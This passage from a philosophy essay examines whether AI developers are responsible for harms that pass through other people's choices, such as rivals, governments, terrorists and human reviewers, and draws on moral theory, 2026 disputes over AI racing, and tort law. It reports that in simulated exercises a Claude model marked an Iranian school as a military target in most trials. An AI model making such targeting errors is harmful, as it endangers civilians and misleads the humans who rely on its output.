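This does not help the shopper very much. The Paralysis Argument can do without the claim that she does harm, as long as the reason against what she does is stronger than the reasons to benefit people or to protect them. Barry and Øverland think you may not enable one death to save one life, but may sometimes do so to save two. If we therefore let enabling a death count as −1.5, going out scores

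0.5 × (−1.5) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.25,

which is still worse than sitting still. Calling the shopper an enabler makes the problem smaller without removing it.

But Arms Trader is a very special case, because the seller knows who the buyer is and what he plans to do. A reader commenting on *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the case "close to a strawman" for this reason. The reader pointed out that we may blame an arms trader, but we do not even consider blaming every supply chain that made some murder possible. Arms Trader shows that the seller is not excused just because the dictator chose freely, but it does not show that we have a strong reason to avoid every contribution to harm, however little we know about where it leads.

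Still, intervening choices alone seem unable to justify excusing the shopper while condemning the arms trader. If other people's choices excuse the shopper, they also excuse the arms trader, because the dictator's choice is at least as free as a careless driver's. If such choices are no excuse, whatever condemns the arms trader seems to condemn the shopper too.

Intentions do not distinguish the shopper from the arms trader either. The blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) reports David O'Brien's suggestion that the strict rules might cover only harms that we intend or use as a means to our goals. The shopper doesn't intend the harm or use it as a means, but the same may be true of the arms trader if he only wants the money. On this view, side effects can still make an act wrong when they outweigh its benefits. But the dictator gets the weapons whatever this trader does, so weighing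 harms against benefits gives the trader no reason to refuse.

### Whether anyone's risk goes up

In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (2020), Charlotte Unruh tries to escape the dilemma without using a shield. Unruh begins with the thought that the shopper's victims are too remote. If a woman gives birth to a child who poisons someone decades later, we would not say that the mother did harm. Perhaps the strong reason against doing harm applies only when the harm follows directly from our actions or is reasonably foreseeable.

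Unruh finds this plausible but does not think it solves the problem. The shopper cannot foresee who will die or when, but she can foresee that some people will. Similarly, someone who knows that an unknown chemical will eventually turn poisonous clearly has a strong reason not to tip it into a well, even if they have no idea when the poison will form or what it will do. Unruh thinks that people who order someone else to tip in the chemical can also count as doing harm, so she is not relying on the idea that an intervening agent shields earlier agents from counting as doing harm.

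Her solution is to ask whether the act raises anyone's risk. In one case, Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it will probably fall on the traffic. In another, a rock is already on the rail, and Ann replaces it with an identical one. The new rock is just as likely to fall, though probably at a different moment and onto a different car. If the rock she placed kills a driver, her act led to that death in both cases, but it raised the drivers' risk only in the first.

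The trip to the supermarket is like replacing the rock. For anyone who might be alive 200 years from now, the trip is as likely to prevent their early death as to cause it, so their risk stays the same. In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) defends the view that when an act does not increase anyone's risk of suffering harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against merely allowing it. On this view, the shopper may make the trip.

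This also helps with a thought experiment that MacAskill and Mogensen use to support their argument. You can win a dollar by rolling a pair of enchanted dice, which will save a life if the result is low and kill someone if it is high. It seems wrong to roll, and they think the shopper is in much the same position. But we naturally imagine that the person who might die was perfectly safe until you picked up the dice. If so, rolling them raises that person's risk of death from zero to about 50 percent. The trip to the supermarket doesn't raise anyone's risk by anything close to that.

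An example in the Forum essay gives some further support to Unruh's view. You cut off a driver named Eric in traffic without knowing that he is on his way to rob a bank. He arrives a few minutes late, and the robbery goes differently than it would have. In a sense you caused that particular robbery, but you did not harm its victims. Even if you had known about Eric's plan, you would have had no reason to avoid delaying him.

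Intervening choices have no special role in this argument. On Unruh's view, people's choices matter because they help make distant effects unpredictable, and the weather can do that too. If your trip affected the future only through the weather, she could excuse you for the same reason. But if an act does raise someone's risk, the fact that the danger passes through another person's decision is not an excuse.

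Arms Trader, however, is a difficult case for Unruh's view. If the dictator is certain to get the same weapons elsewhere, the sale does not increase anyone's risk, so on her view the reason against it loses its special weight. She discusses a similar case, in which someone else will shoot the victim if you don't, and agrees that you clearly should not shoot. She suggests that our judgment reflects uncertainty, since the victim might escape if you don't shoot. A real arms trader also could not be certain that refusing would make no difference. But if we stipulate that it would make none and still think the sale is wrong, we need another explanation, such as complicity.

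Firm A cannot use Unruh's reply to defend itself by saying that its model will save as many people as it kills. MacAskill and Mogensen raise a similar issue with an AI-controlled ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. Everyone in town is safer overall with the ambulance, yet buying it seems wrong. Unruh agrees, and explains that the moral question is whether an act increases the risk of some particular harm, not whether it makes people worse off on balance. A company whose product causes one kind of cancer and prevents another still gives its customers a higher risk of the first kind. Likewise, if Firm A's model makes an engineered plague more likely, there is a strong, though perhaps not decisive, reason against releasing it, even if it also helps cure heart disease.

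### What Firm A could foresee

Unruh's reply protects people whose acts do not increase anyone's risk, but it remains unclear how much Firm A must be able to know about a risk before that risk counts. Like Frowe, James Lenman thinks foreseeability matters, but he makes the more general claim that we should ordinarily ignore an effect when deciding what to do if even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee it.

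"Foreseeable" is hard to define. If it meant that we could know the effect would happen, people would be free to endanger others recklessly. We might instead call an effect foreseeable if its probability exceeds some fixed threshold. MacAskill and Mogensen argue against this with a case called Button. Pressing a button will give you a modest benefit, but it has a chance, just below the threshold, of killing someone. You are about to press it when you learn that it might kill a million people instead, with the same probability.

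Suppose Firm A ignores any risk with a probability below 1 in 1,000. It would then ignore a 9 in 10,000 chance of disaster whether the disaster would kill one person or a million, even though the expected number of deaths rises from 0.0009 to 900. So the firm cannot dismiss a catastrophe just because it is unlikely. The more people a disaster could kill, the smaller the probability that should concern the firm.

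But if we consider the size of the harm as well as its probability, the argument again counts against the shopper's trip, because its distant effects are enormous. Foreseeability therefore does not resolve the dilemma by itself. She can foresee that people will die as a result of her trip, but not that more people will die than if she stays at home, or that any particular person will be in more danger. For this argument, Firm A needs to ask whether it could foresee an *increase* in risk.

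The Norwegian philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli offers a more detailed test, which he developed for climate change, nuclear waste and biotechnology. Ekeli (2004), in *Environmental Risks, Uncertainty and Intergenerational Ethics*, holds that we are responsible for an action only if we could have foreseen that it might harm others or put them at risk. He distinguishes between three situations:

- In a situation of risk, we know what could go wrong and how likely it is.
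- In a situation of uncertainty, we know what could go wrong but cannot put a number on it.
- In a situation of ignorance, we do not know what could go wrong.

Ignorance is the only excuse, and only when it was unavoidable. Someone who shoots another person in the mistaken belief that the gun is empty is still responsible, because they should have checked. A firm that does not test its model for dangerous abilities is in a similar position.

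For future generations, Ekeli adds two conditions. The danger must threaten people's ability to meet basic physical needs, such as food, water, clean air and freedom from life-threatening disease. We can be confident that people will still have these needs in the distant future, although we know little about what else they will want. The claim of danger must also be supported by "scientifically based harm scenarios," which others can examine and criticize. If both conditions hold, we should avoid the activity, regulate it to make the harm less likely, or set aside resources and knowledge so that later people can deal with it. This presumption is strong, but other considerations can sometimes outweigh it.

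The date of the harm does not matter in itself. If we can foresee that badly stored nuclear waste will endanger people, Ekeli thinks it makes no moral difference whether the harm comes in ten years, five hundred or several thousand.

Several versions of Firm A's story clearly threaten basic needs, since a government starves people in one and a terrorist builds a weapon in another. The requirement for scientific support is harder to assess. An expert survey like Saeri and colleagues' shows that specialists take a danger seriously, but a test showing that a model can help someone produce a pathogen is much better evidence. With such a result, Firm A would know what could go wrong and would mainly be unsure who would do it, when, and how likely it was.

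However, it is much easier to foresee that AI might contribute to a catastrophe by 2080 than to foresee that *this model* will still matter by then. Defenses may improve, or newer systems may make the model obsolete. Ekeli himself emphasizes that we cannot predict the pace or direction of technological change. Firm A therefore has a better excuse for a harm in 2080 than for the same harm in 2030 because it had less reason to think that its release would add to the later danger, rather than because of the fifty-year delay itself.

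Some of Firm A's distant effects are like the shopper's. Its employees drive to work, its conferences introduce couples to each other, and its products keep people up at night. All of this changes who is born, and some of those people will become murderers. Firm A has no reason to think these effects will do more harm than good, and nobody should hold them against it. The attacks its model could enable are different, because researchers have described that danger in public and the firm's own tests confirm it. There is no reason to expect that releasing the model will prevent as many of these attacks as it causes, unless the model also helps people defend against them.

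Experts may disagree about how serious the danger is, and Ekeli finds problems with every way of handling their disagreement. If we wait for agreement, it may come too late to prevent irreversible damage. If we always act on the most pessimistic theory, we may give up large benefits. We could let experts and the affected parties decide together, but people who do not exist yet cannot take part, and it is not obvious who should represent them.

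Real ignorance does not necessarily free Firm A from all duties. Ekeli discusses Ian Hacking's observation that new technologies regularly have harmful effects that nobody could have predicted. We cannot blame people for failing to predict a particular effect, but Ekeli shares Hacking's sense that we may still have a duty to take precautions, because we know from experience to expect surprises. Firm A might therefore have a duty to monitor its model and keep some money in reserve, even if it would not be to blame for an unforeseeable disaster.

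### The generations in between

The people who live between Firm A's release and 2080 might also prevent the catastrophe by passing laws, building defenses or shutting down dangerous systems. If they do nothing, Firm A might argue that the disaster was their fault, because they knew more than the firm did and had decades to act.

These other people may well be to blame, but that does not clear Firm A, just as Omar's decision to withhold the antidote does not clear Stringer in Blomberg's poisoning case. Unlike Omar, most of them would not be choosing knowingly, because they would be unaware of the danger or would expect someone else to deal with it.

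Firm A can reasonably say that later efforts make a catastrophe less likely, but Ekeli warns against relying on future inventions to solve the problems we create. Later technology may be better but still not good enough, and it may bring new dangers. We do not know how it will develop, so assuming that it will solve these problems is as much a mistake as assuming that it won't. Ekeli also cites the legal scholar Christopher Stone, who points out that large and expensive solutions require political commitment, especially when markets will not reward anyone for developing them.

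The generations in between may also have interests that conflict with those of later people. Stone describes a scenario in which burning fossil fuels freely benefits everyone for several generations, then has terrible consequences after about 200 years. Until then, each generation has a selfish reason to keep burning them. An AI system could create the same problem if it made people rich in 2050 and 2065 and became dangerous only in 2080. It would be naive to count on people in 2065 to turn it off. They could also tell themselves that their children would be better able to handle it, just as Firm A might have done.

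Ekeli does think the existence of later helpers sometimes matters. Only people alive today can meet today's basic needs, whereas several generations can help meet the needs of people in the distant future. If Firm A's model would prevent a famine now, this might justify accepting some risk to people in 2080, but better advertising would not justify the same risk.

### When Firm A can still stop the harm

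Firm A may itself be one of the agents who can intervene later, like the poisoner with the teapot who can still warn her victim. In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh says that an agent who fails to act in such a case "lets herself do harm", and treats this as an unusual kind of allowing harm. The agent has a stronger reason to prevent the harm than a bystander would, but a weaker one than the reason against doing new harm. For example, the poisoner must put her own victim ahead of strangers, but she may not run over a pedestrian to warn two victims.

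Unruh explains this by saying that we have a special duty to people we have wronged by putting them in danger. She thinks we have the same duty to people we can foresee wronging. Someone who tends to drive drunk should book a taxi before going out, even if donating the fare to charity would do more good. The duty also doesn't depend on having been at fault. If you made someone tea from a jar labeled "sugar" that another person had filled with arsenic, you would still have to hurry back to them once you found out.

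Institutions can also let themselves do harm, as long as they can affect the outcome and persist over time. Unruh imagines a city council that buys cheap, faulty railway switches and years later decides not to replace them. It is still the same council, even if its members have changed. An interest group that had no part in the purchase and now fails to pressure the council would merely allow harm.

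Firm A is like the council. If it discovers in 2040 that its model can help people build weapons, it cannot excuse itself by saying that the engineers who released the model have all retired. It should deal with its own model before spending money on unrelated good causes. But it may not do serious new harm in the process, for example by releasing a program that destroys copies of the model but also shuts down hospitals.

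If Firm A has only ever sold access to its model, it can cut off customers or withdraw the model altogether, but it cannot get back copies of an open-weight model. Suppose, to use invented numbers, there is a 1 percent chance that the model will turn out to be dangerous, and the firm would notice and withdraw it in time in nine out of ten such cases. Selling access then carries a 0.1 percent risk of disaster, while open release carries the full 1 percent because the firm cannot withdraw the model even if it notices the danger. A firm that plans an open release should therefore look much harder for dangers beforehand.

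Even if open release spares Firm A from later duties, because nobody has to do what they cannot do, it may be wrong for the firm to make itself unable to act. In a similar case of Unruh's, Third Button, an agent knows that she is going to start a process that will kill one person and save five others, whom she has already endangered. She can now disable the only button that would let her stop it. Unruh does not think the doctrine about doing and allowing tells us whether the agent may do this, partly because the five would die if she stopped the process. But Unruh notes that if we ought to reverse a wrong decision when we can, it seems equally plausible that we should not prevent ourselves from reversing it.

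Firm A's choice is easier to judge if withdrawing a dangerous model would cost only money. The choice is closer to Unruh's case if hospitals or power grids depend on the model. Open release would then protect these services from a sudden withdrawal, but nobody could take the model away from a terrorist.

Selling access still leaves some things outside the developer's control. In the running example, Firm A passes on a training method as well as a model, and nobody can withdraw a method once other people have learned it. Firm B also has its own copy of the model and builds new systems from it. By 2040, shutting down the original might achieve very little unless Firm A had kept a contractual right to make Firm B stop too. Without that right, Firm A could still warn people about what the model can do, share what it knows about the flaw, and help pay for defenses.

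## Later developers and governments as intervening agents

Firm B took over Firm A's model and training method, so Firm A supplied the means for whatever Firm B did next. Many later developers will never use Firm A's work. Suppose instead that Firm B has its own researchers and method, and plans two years of safety tests before releasing its first powerful model. Then Firm A announces a breakthrough, Firm B's investors panic, and Firm B skips the tests. Firm A has triggered a careless release without supplying any of the means for it.

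Suppose that Firm B ignores Firm A and would have released an equally dangerous model on the same day anyway. Firm B is then not an intervening agent, because its choice does not come between Firm A's release and the catastrophe. Firm A could still cite Firm B in its defense, but only to argue that the people of 2080 would have been no better off if Firm A had never existed.

People who say "if we don't build it, someone else will" often fail to distinguish these situations. To the extent that Firm B hurried because of Firm A's announcement, its haste is not evidence that the catastrophe would have happened anyway. The running example has so far ruled out this defense by assuming that there would have been no catastrophe without Firm A's model, but we now drop that assumption.

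### Whether it matters that someone else would have done it

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the defense in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In one of his examples, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons and points out that somebody equally good would otherwise take it. Glover thought that anyone who judges acts by their results has to take this defense seriously, but he also thought that people who use it tend to forget side effects, such as the encouragement they give to others.

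Glover was less patient with people who say that their own contribution is too small to count. He imagined a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's plate. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover argued that each bandit does a hundredth of the harm to each of a hundred villagers, which is as bad as stealing one whole lunch.

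Polkamp (2019), in *Individual contributions to collective harm*, objects to Barry and Øverland that a group's wrongdoing does not imply that each member acts wrongly by joining in. The objection also applies to Glover, because dividing the harm by a hundred assumes that each bandit has done some of it, which a bandit would deny. It isn't very damaging to Glover's example, since every villager would have had one more bean if one bandit had stayed at home. It is more serious for the weapons scientist, because his refusal might change nothing, leaving nothing to divide.

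The scientist is replaceable because someone else will do the work if he doesn't. In cases of overdetermination, everyone acts, and together they do more than enough to cause the harm. In Barry's example from *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, ten people, acting separately, dump waste into a river and fatally poison Sally, who lives downstream. Any five loads would have been enough to kill her, so each of the ten can truthfully say that she would have died anyway. Barry thinks we would be right to scoff at this excuse. If it were a good one, Sally's family would have a claim against the polluters if there had been only five of them, but not if there were ten.

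Barry then supposes that one of the ten, Susan, knows in advance that enough of the others will dump their waste to kill Sally. He thinks Susan may add her own load if doing so will save two other innocent people, but not if her load is necessary for Sally's death, even though the two would still be saved. So the reason against contributing is weaker when the contribution makes no difference, but it does not disappear, since Susan cannot justify dumping her waste merely because the town dump is less convenient.

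Susan may also owe Sally compensation afterward. Suppose Susan will lose her job unless she uses the river. Barry is unsure whether this would justify using it, but he thinks she would have to help compensate Sally even if it did. It would be fairest for all the contributors to share the cost equally, but if the others cannot pay, Barry doubts that Susan would owe only a tiny fraction.

If several firms release models that could each have helped the terrorist of 2080, they are in much the same position as the polluters. Firm A would need a better reason than profit to release its model, because making a profit is closer to saving a trip to the dump than to saving two lives. Helping researchers cure a disease would be a better reason, and it would justify more if other firms were certain to create the same danger.

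However, Susan *knows* what the others will do, and Firm A can only guess. Suppose a model of this kind has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that kills a million people, so that 10,000 deaths are expected on average. Firm A is 90 percent sure that a rival will release an equally dangerous model on the same day, and that two such models are no worse than one. There is still a 10 percent chance that everything depends on Firm A, so its release adds

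0.10 × 10,000 = 1,000 expected deaths.

Firm A is probably right that it makes no difference, but this is a very poor reason to go ahead.

Shelly Kagan has used similar arithmetic to argue that people can have reason to avoid acts that usually change nothing. In his example, which Polkamp describes, a shop orders another 25 chickens for every 25 it sells. A purchase usually has no effect on how many chickens die. But if the day's sales come to an exact multiple of 25, one fewer purchase would have meant 25 fewer deaths. Since the chance of that is 1 in 25, each purchase causes one chicken's death on average.

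Kagan concedes that this gives buyers no reason to hold back if they know that 67 chickens will sell that day, since 66 sales would lead to the same two orders. Barry and Øverland can still object to the first 50 purchases, because they think the possibility that an act is part of what actually causes the harm counts against it. But they have no objection to the last 17 buyers, who know that they come too late. Polkamp finds this hard to accept, because some conduct seems wrong even when people know that it comes too late to contribute to the harm.

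A developer that released a dangerous model after the terrorist had already used someone else's could be in the position of those last 17 buyers. But it could hardly know that its model would come too late to contribute to any attack over the next fifty years, and another open-weight model might reach people who could not get the others.

### Racing and the dispute of 2026

In 2026 people argued publicly about who was pushing whom to race, and mostly about the role of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his side in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers." This argument rests partly on the claim that Anthropic is replaceable, so that if it stopped, AI would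 still arrive and worse people might control it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) defended the more ambitious claim that a careful company at the frontier can make the *total* risk from AI smaller than it would be without that company. Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes. They may also copy its good practices to compete for staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies soon take more interest in the practice.

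Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic induces others to race toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as toward better practices. Since Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place, Mowshowitz thinks running both races is a bad tradeoff. Joe Benton thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and his *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) does not single out one company as the cause.

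The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organization, led a harsher attack on November 18, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first." By Hiscott and Hendrycks's count in *AISN #86* (2026), more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. Among them was Jeff McMahan, the philosopher who devised the case of the firefighter's net. The statement is only a few sentences long, however, and does not try to show what rival developers would have done without Anthropic.

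Even if Anthropic did make its rivals hurry, that would not settle whether it is responsible for what they do in their hurry. Suppose two drivers race each other through a town and one hits a child. The other driver would have a weak defense in saying that they supplied neither the car nor the fuel. But if a driver keeps to the speed limit and a vain stranger speeds past because he hates being behind anyone, the first driver is not to blame for the stranger's speeding, despite having triggered it.

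Whether a developer is responsible for triggering a race depends largely on whether its own speed was justified and whether it could foresee how rivals would respond. Amodei's concession settles the question of foresight, at least in general terms. The justification for the developer's speed depends on whether the claim about total risk is true.

Some invented numbers show how much has to go right. Suppose that without Firm A, other companies' systems carry a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Firm A's good example lowers this by 3 percentage points, the haste it causes raises it by 1, and Firm A's own systems add 1. Treating the risks as simply additive, the total is

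10 − 3 + 1 + 1 = 9 percent.

If the haste adds 3 points instead of 1, the total is 11 percent and the world is safer without Firm A. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The people best placed to estimate them also have a lot of money at stake. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion.

Even if the claim is true, it doesn't allow a developer to disclaim responsibility for its rivals' choices. Amodei counts other companies' safer practices among the effects of Anthropic's conduct, although those companies adopt them freely. If free choices broke the causal chain, Anthropic would deserve no credit for those practices. It therefore cannot take that credit and also disclaim responsibility for the acceleration on the grounds that its rivals chose to speed up. The company could reply that it wants only the safer practices. That is relevant to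 how much blame it deserves, but people can be responsible for side effects that they foresee and do not want.

The claim about total risk works best as a defense when a rival's system causes the disaster, because Firm A could then say it had made that disaster less likely. If Firm A's own system causes it, the victims could reply that Firm A should have set a good example with a safer system.

### How much a few months matter

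Amodei's November essay contains some evidence that frontier developers are replaceable. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic had just delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and Amodei calls this a very substantial delay in such a close race.

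If rivals are that close, one company's restraint may give everyone else little extra time. But we cannot infer from today's gap how fast the field would have moved if Anthropic had never existed. A company that has led for years may have shown others what to build and attracted money to the whole industry.

It would also be a mistake to treat a few months as nothing. In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. A developer who believes this cannot also argue that its release was harmless because a rival would have caught up within a year. The rival's model would have arrived in a world with another year's worth of defenses. (Barry and Øverland make a similar point about a man who drowns when his neighbors shovel waste into a lake. He might have drowned anyway, but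 perhaps not as soon.)

### Researchers who could be replaced

People who work at these companies can also use replaceability as a defense. An engineer might reason, like Glover's scientist, that somebody less careful would otherwise get the job. In October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, addressed these people directly in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio (2026) acknowledges real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack, but thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough.

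Bengio also rejects the reason that companies and governments give for racing to build AI. They argue that the United States must get there before China, and each American company thinks it must get there before the others because only it would use the technology morally. The companies cannot all be right about that. Bengio thinks that neither country nor any of the companies is prepared to build AI safely, which would mean that replacing one developer with another matters less than the developers suppose.

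If every company is unprepared, it may make little difference who fills a post at one of them, which could help an engineer justify staying. Bengio answers that people who leave can do something useful elsewhere, such as at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI. An engineer who is replaceable at the company may still be badly needed somewhere else. To defend staying, the engineer has to compare the job with the best alternative, not just with what a successor would do in it.

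### Governments that use the technology

In the version of the running example with a repressive government, the last agent is a state. Unlike other customers, a state can have the authority to do things nobody else may do, such as fight wars and imprison people. A developer might argue that it should not second-guess a lawful government, and therefore bears less responsibility for what that government does.

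The American Defense Department took a similar position in February 2026, when it wanted Anthropic to permit use of its technology for "all lawful purposes." According to an unnamed source cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Emil Michael, the department's undersecretary for research and engineering, had argued that the government, not individual companies, should have the final say over how it used the technology. Anthropic kept two limits, refusing to support mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, as Amodei explained in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). The government decided to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says 'we are patriotic Americans'* that President Trump accused the company of endangering troops.

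The government's position has some merit, because voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, while most people have no say in what a company's managers decide. Amodei also wanted Congress to set the rules, so both sides accepted that public institutions should decide many of these questions. If a developer supplies a government that has working courts and a free press, it may reasonably expect those institutions to prevent some abuses.

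But this is a reason to think that the sale was justified or that abuse was unlikely. It does not show that a government's choice has a special power to break causal chains. Suppose Firm A sells the same system to an army and to a private security company, with equally strong evidence that each buyer will use it to shoot peaceful protesters. It would be strange to say that Firm A is less to blame for the deaths the army causes because the army has a legal right to carry guns, since the army's authority does not extend to shooting those people.

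"Lawful" also means little in the relevant scenario, because a government that crushes and starves part of its population can usually pass laws that permit it to do so. Arms Trader involves a government too, and the dictator's official position does not make the sale look any better.

Legal authority can even weaken a developer's defense, because under Hart and Honoré's principle, an official's choice is not free if the law required it. But if the government had forced Firm A to hand over its model, Firm A's own choice would not have been free either, and that is a much better excuse than having a government as a customer.

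Over fifty years, a government can also change. Suppose a democracy has a 1 percent chance each year of turning into a repressive state. The chance that this happens at least once in fifty years is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39, or about 39 percent.

The 1 percent figure is invented. The system Firm A sold would be obsolete long before that period ended, but surveillance networks and the habit of relying on them can outlast the software. A firm that sells to a trustworthy government should therefore ask what an untrustworthy successor could do with what it inherits.

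### When a human makes the final decision

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a missile struck an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, reports that the Pentagon hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using an AI platform that ran Claude. In a Bloomberg interview that June, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called the strike terrible and said he did not know what role Claude had played, if any. He added that this kind of use did not violate Anthropic's policies because "a human makes the final decision."

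The platform ran Claude, but that does not establish that Claude helped select the school. Amodei said that Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models, so even the company could not tell whether Claude had been involved in the selection.

Amodei was explaining why the use had not broken the company's rules, not whether the company shares responsibility for a mistake. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI system had wrongly listed a school as a military building and an officer had approved the strike. Even on Hart and Honoré's principle, the officer's approval would not break the causal chain, because he, like the nurse with the swapped vials, acted without knowing the relevant facts and was at worst careless.

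A human decision can still make such mistakes rarer, which is a good reason for a developer to insist on one. How much rarer depends on what the human can check and how long they have. If 50 officers worked around the clock and shared 1,000 targets, each target would get

(50 × 24 hours) ÷ 1,000 = 1.2 hours, or 72 minutes.

With five officers, each target would get about seven minutes. Planners may have studied many of the targets for months beforehand, and the number of people who reviewed them is not public. But an officer who sees only what the system displays may approve its mistakes regardless of how much time is available.

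In November, International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reported that the evaluation company Vals AI had run simulated targeting exercises with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The model marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69 to 72 percent of trials. A developer who supplies such a model for targeting can therefore no longer treat this kind of error as a remote possibility. If the developer expects the human reviewer to catch the error, it needs some reason to believe that the reviewer can. The exercises are not evidence about what happened in February, because a different model was in use then and a simulation leaves out the military's own checks.

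### Governments that fail to act

A government can also contribute to a catastrophe by doing nothing. Suppose that by 2040 every government knows how dangerous systems like Firm A's could become, but none passes a law to control them. Firm A might say that preventing catastrophes is the job of governments.

On Barry and Øverland's test, a government that merely fails to regulate allows harm. This may be a very serious wrong, and more serious than a bystander's failure to help, because governments have a duty to protect people and unusual power to do it. But an arsonist is no less responsible for a fire because the fire department ignored the alarm. Hart and Honoré's principle does little to help Firm A, because slow or distracted legislators don't intend a catastrophe and, in most cases, don't knowingly risk one.

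Developers also have trouble claiming that they expected governments to step in. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, because they act so slowly. Bengio doubts that enough regulation will come in time, even though the companies are asking for it. A developer who shares these expectations has to plan for a world without adequate laws, since it is creating a risk that it doesn't expect governments to contain in time.

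Government inaction partly excuses companies for not doing what they cannot do by themselves. In September, Amodei said that some ways for companies to slow down together raise legal difficulties and need government support. If so, Firm A is not to blame for failing to arrange a slowdown that the law prevented. It could still have delayed its own models, as Anthropic later did. The argument that this would have made little difference raises the same issue as the example of Susan and the river.

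The excuse is also weaker if a company helped cause the inaction. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation." But in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says he publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to block state AI regulation in America without a federal law to replace it, and that he wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Deciding who is right would require looking at particular bills and at what the company said about them in private.

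A developer has a stronger defense if a government has inspected and approved its model than if no inspection took place. Firm A could reasonably rely on competent inspectors to find dangers that it was no better equipped to find itself, but it could not rely on their approval if its own engineers had found a flaw that the inspectors missed. Amodei seems to accept this, since he argues that simply complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability.

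## People who misuse AI, and how the law treats those who supplied it

The voluntary intervention principle would relieve both Firm A and Firm B of responsibility for the terrorist's attack, but it is a principle of criminal law. When an injured person sues a company for carelessness, American courts tend to hold that someone else's wrong does not relieve the company of responsibility if the risk of that very kind of wrong is what made the company's conduct careless.

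### Carelessness about other people's crimes

The rule belongs to negligence law, which requires people who fail to take reasonable care to compensate those they injure. Negligence is part of tort law, which covers most private lawsuits over injuries. The best-known statements of the rule are in the Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarizes what American courts have decided. Judges do not have to follow the Restatements, but many do.

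Under section 448 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), someone whose carelessness merely gave a third person the opportunity to commit a crime is usually not liable for the resulting harm. The careless person can be liable, however, if they realized or should have realized that such an opportunity might arise and that somebody might take it. Under section 449, a third person's act, "whether innocent, negligent, intentionally tortious, or criminal," does not prevent liability if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that make the careless person's conduct negligent.

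The *Restatement (Third)* addresses the same issue in two steps. Under Section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with someone else's misconduct or makes it possible. Section 34 then limits the defendant's liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful.

Bazargan-Forward's example of a worker who leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight shows how the two steps work together. One reason not to leave the keys is that a vandal might drive the machine into something, so the worker is liable if a vandal does. A vandal who instead used the key to scratch a parked car would be acting just as freely, but the worker would not be liable to the car's owner, because the risk of scratches is not a reason to remove the keys.

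*Britton v. Wooten*, a 1991 Kentucky Supreme Court case, involved a possible arsonist, much like Hart and Honoré's story about the forest fire. Grocery store employees had stacked flammable trash against the building the store rented, which then burned down. The trial judge dismissed the claim against the store because someone had probably set the fire on purpose. The Supreme Court reversed, rejecting any general rule that a third person's crime relieves a careless party of liability. If the risk of fire was the reason to keep trash away from the wall, it hardly matters whether an arsonist or a dropped cigarette started the fire.

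A criminal court could consistently acquit the store's employees of arson while a civil court made the store pay. A conviction would condemn and punish the employees for something the arsonist chose to do. The civil court only has to decide whether a careless business or the innocent owner should bear the loss. But the civil rule is hard to reconcile with the idea that a free choice breaks the causal chain, because the store would be paying for the fire and not just for being untidy.

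Foreseeing a crime is not enough to make a supplier liable. A company that sells kitchen knives knows that a few customers will stab people, but selling knives isn't careless, since they are very useful and the company has no practical way to prevent the stabbings. The rule only takes an excuse away from defendants who were careless. Firm A could foresee some misuse and still owe nothing if it tested its model thoroughly, protected it well and had good reasons to release it.

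### What a victim would have to prove against a developer

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a case close to that of Firm A and the terrorist, except that it happens within months. A company releases a powerful AI system without carefully checking how people could misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. A criminal uses it to create malicious software that does millions of dollars of damage. The criminal could not have done this without the system, or if the system had had reasonable safeguards. According to the paper, existing American law would plausibly make the company pay.

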